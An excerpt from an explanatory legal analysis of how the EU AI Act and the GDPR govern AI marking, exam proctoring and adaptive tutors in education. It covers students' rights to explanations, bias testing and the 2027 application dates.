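| Who decides | A program alone, including one whose score someone else draws strongly on | The deployer, on the basis of the system's output; a person may be involved |
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
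| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Who has to answer | The controller | The deployer |
| Deadline | Normally one month | None in the article |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them in each case | No rule in the article, but EU or national law can create exceptions |
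| Where to complain | The data protection authority | The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act |

Students should be able to meet the condition about fundamental rights fairly easily, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects education and forbids discrimination, and the condition depends on whether the student herself considers the effect harmful.

Suppose a lecturer finds a student guilty of cheating after reviewing the recordings that a monitoring program flagged. Article 86 obliges the university to explain the program's part in the decision. The lecturer could write: "The program flagged three moments in your exam. In two of them you were looking out of the window. In the third you were reading from your phone, and I based my decision on that." This describes the program's role and the main element of the decision, and the student doesn't need to know why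 the program flagged the phone.

A mark is a harder case, because "The program proposed 41% and I agreed" also describes the program's role but leaves out the reasons for the 41%. The courts will have to decide whether those reasons are among the "main elements of the decision". They should count, because an explanation of a mark is hardly meaningful without them. But the Act's wording is less demanding than the Court's standard under the GDPR, and a university could argue that the lecturer's own reasons are enough.

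A university can resist a request under the GDPR by insisting that a lecturer made the decision. But if the program is a high-risk AI system, Article 86 can still apply when the lecturer relied on its output. A student who doesn't know how the university reached her mark should therefore cite both her GDPR right and Article 86. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new review, so she still needs the GDPR or the university's appeal procedure for that.

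### How far the Act closes the gaps

| Gap | Does the Act meet it? | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that a tool measures learning | Partly | Articles 13 and 15 |
| Tools that only advise the teacher | Largely | Articles 26(11) and 86 |
| Many small decisions | Mostly not, on the Commission's reading | Annex III, point 3(b) and (c) |
| Bias across a cohort | Partly | Articles 4a, 10 and 27 |
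| Explanations that help people learn | No | None |

**Measuring learning.** The AI Act requires a provider to state how accurate its program is, but the provider chooses the measure. For marking, that will usually be agreement with human examiners, which the word counter achieved even though it measured only length. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so no independent body has to test marking software before it goes on sale. The documentation will at least give critics specific claims to challenge.

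**Advice to teachers.** The Act does best here because it covers systems that only assist with a decision. It can even cover a lecturer's use of a general chatbot. Under Article 25, a deployer that puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This could happen to a university that has its staff mark exams with a chatbot. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If it has, the university would have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

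**Adaptive tutors.** The Commission's draft limits point 3(b) to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and excludes formative assessment, which is meant to help the student improve. The draft treats adaptive learning systems, intelligent tutors and learning analytics platforms as formative because they generally don't make final decisions about anyone's education. A tutoring system becomes high-risk if teachers are meant to use its reports for final grades. Emma's system, which only chooses her exercises, would not be high-risk, although Bellas and colleagues thought it was.

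The wording of the Act supports Bellas and colleagues. Point 3(b) expressly includes evaluations used "to steer the learning process", and adaptive tutors continually use evaluations this way. The Commission has a practical reason for its reading, since otherwise every compulsory vocabulary trainer might need the same paperwork as an admissions system. But this is an argument for changing the Annex, and the Court of Justice may not accept it as an interpretation of the current text. According to Kowalski (2026), the guidelines were still a draft in mid-August.

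**Bias.** Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for bias. The new Article 4a also lets schools use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to discrimination. This removes part of the obstacle the GDPR creates. But the article explicitly imposes no duty on schools to look for bias, and it forbids them to pass the sensitive data to others. A school with 40 second-language writers therefore could not pool their data with other schools' data, and 40 pupils are too few to detect the difference between 10% and 15%. The provider may have enough data, but only if it collects them separately.

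Article 13 of the AI Act covers the information a school needs to operate the system, and Article 86 covers what a person needs after an adverse decision. Neither requires an explanation that would help Emma learn fractions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, to which Bellas and colleagues refer, does not require one either. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and its convention sets general obligations for states, not teaching standards for schools.

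### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, and the Council adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, the date in the Council's earlier position. The European Parliament and the Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. They did not change the list of high-risk uses, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes.

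The delay covers Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27, but not the whole Act. The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025. Schools must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the law has made clear since July 2026 that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 4a on bias testing is already in force. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Newly marketed text generators must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and older ones had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If these marks survive copying and rewriting, they could one day be better evidence that a text is AI-generated than a detector's result.

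It is unclear whether students can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. The legislature did not postpone this article, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. A student can argue that her university's marking program is listed in Annex III and that she can already demand an explanation. The university can reply that the program is not yet high-risk, because Article 6, which gives the listed systems that status, does not apply until December 2027. The university's argument is slightly stronger, because a right that depends on a classification is difficult to apply before the classification exists. Until a court decides, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

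If a provider puts a system on the market before December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only once its design changes significantly. The date that counts is when the first copy went on the market, so a private college could buy an unchanged marking program in 2029 and still be exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. How long the exemption lasts for other systems will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model inside a marking program should probably count, since the new model may mark the same essay differently.

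A school that buys software before December 2027 can use the contract to ask for the Article 13 information and to require the supplier to comply with the high-risk rules from that date, even if the design has not changed.
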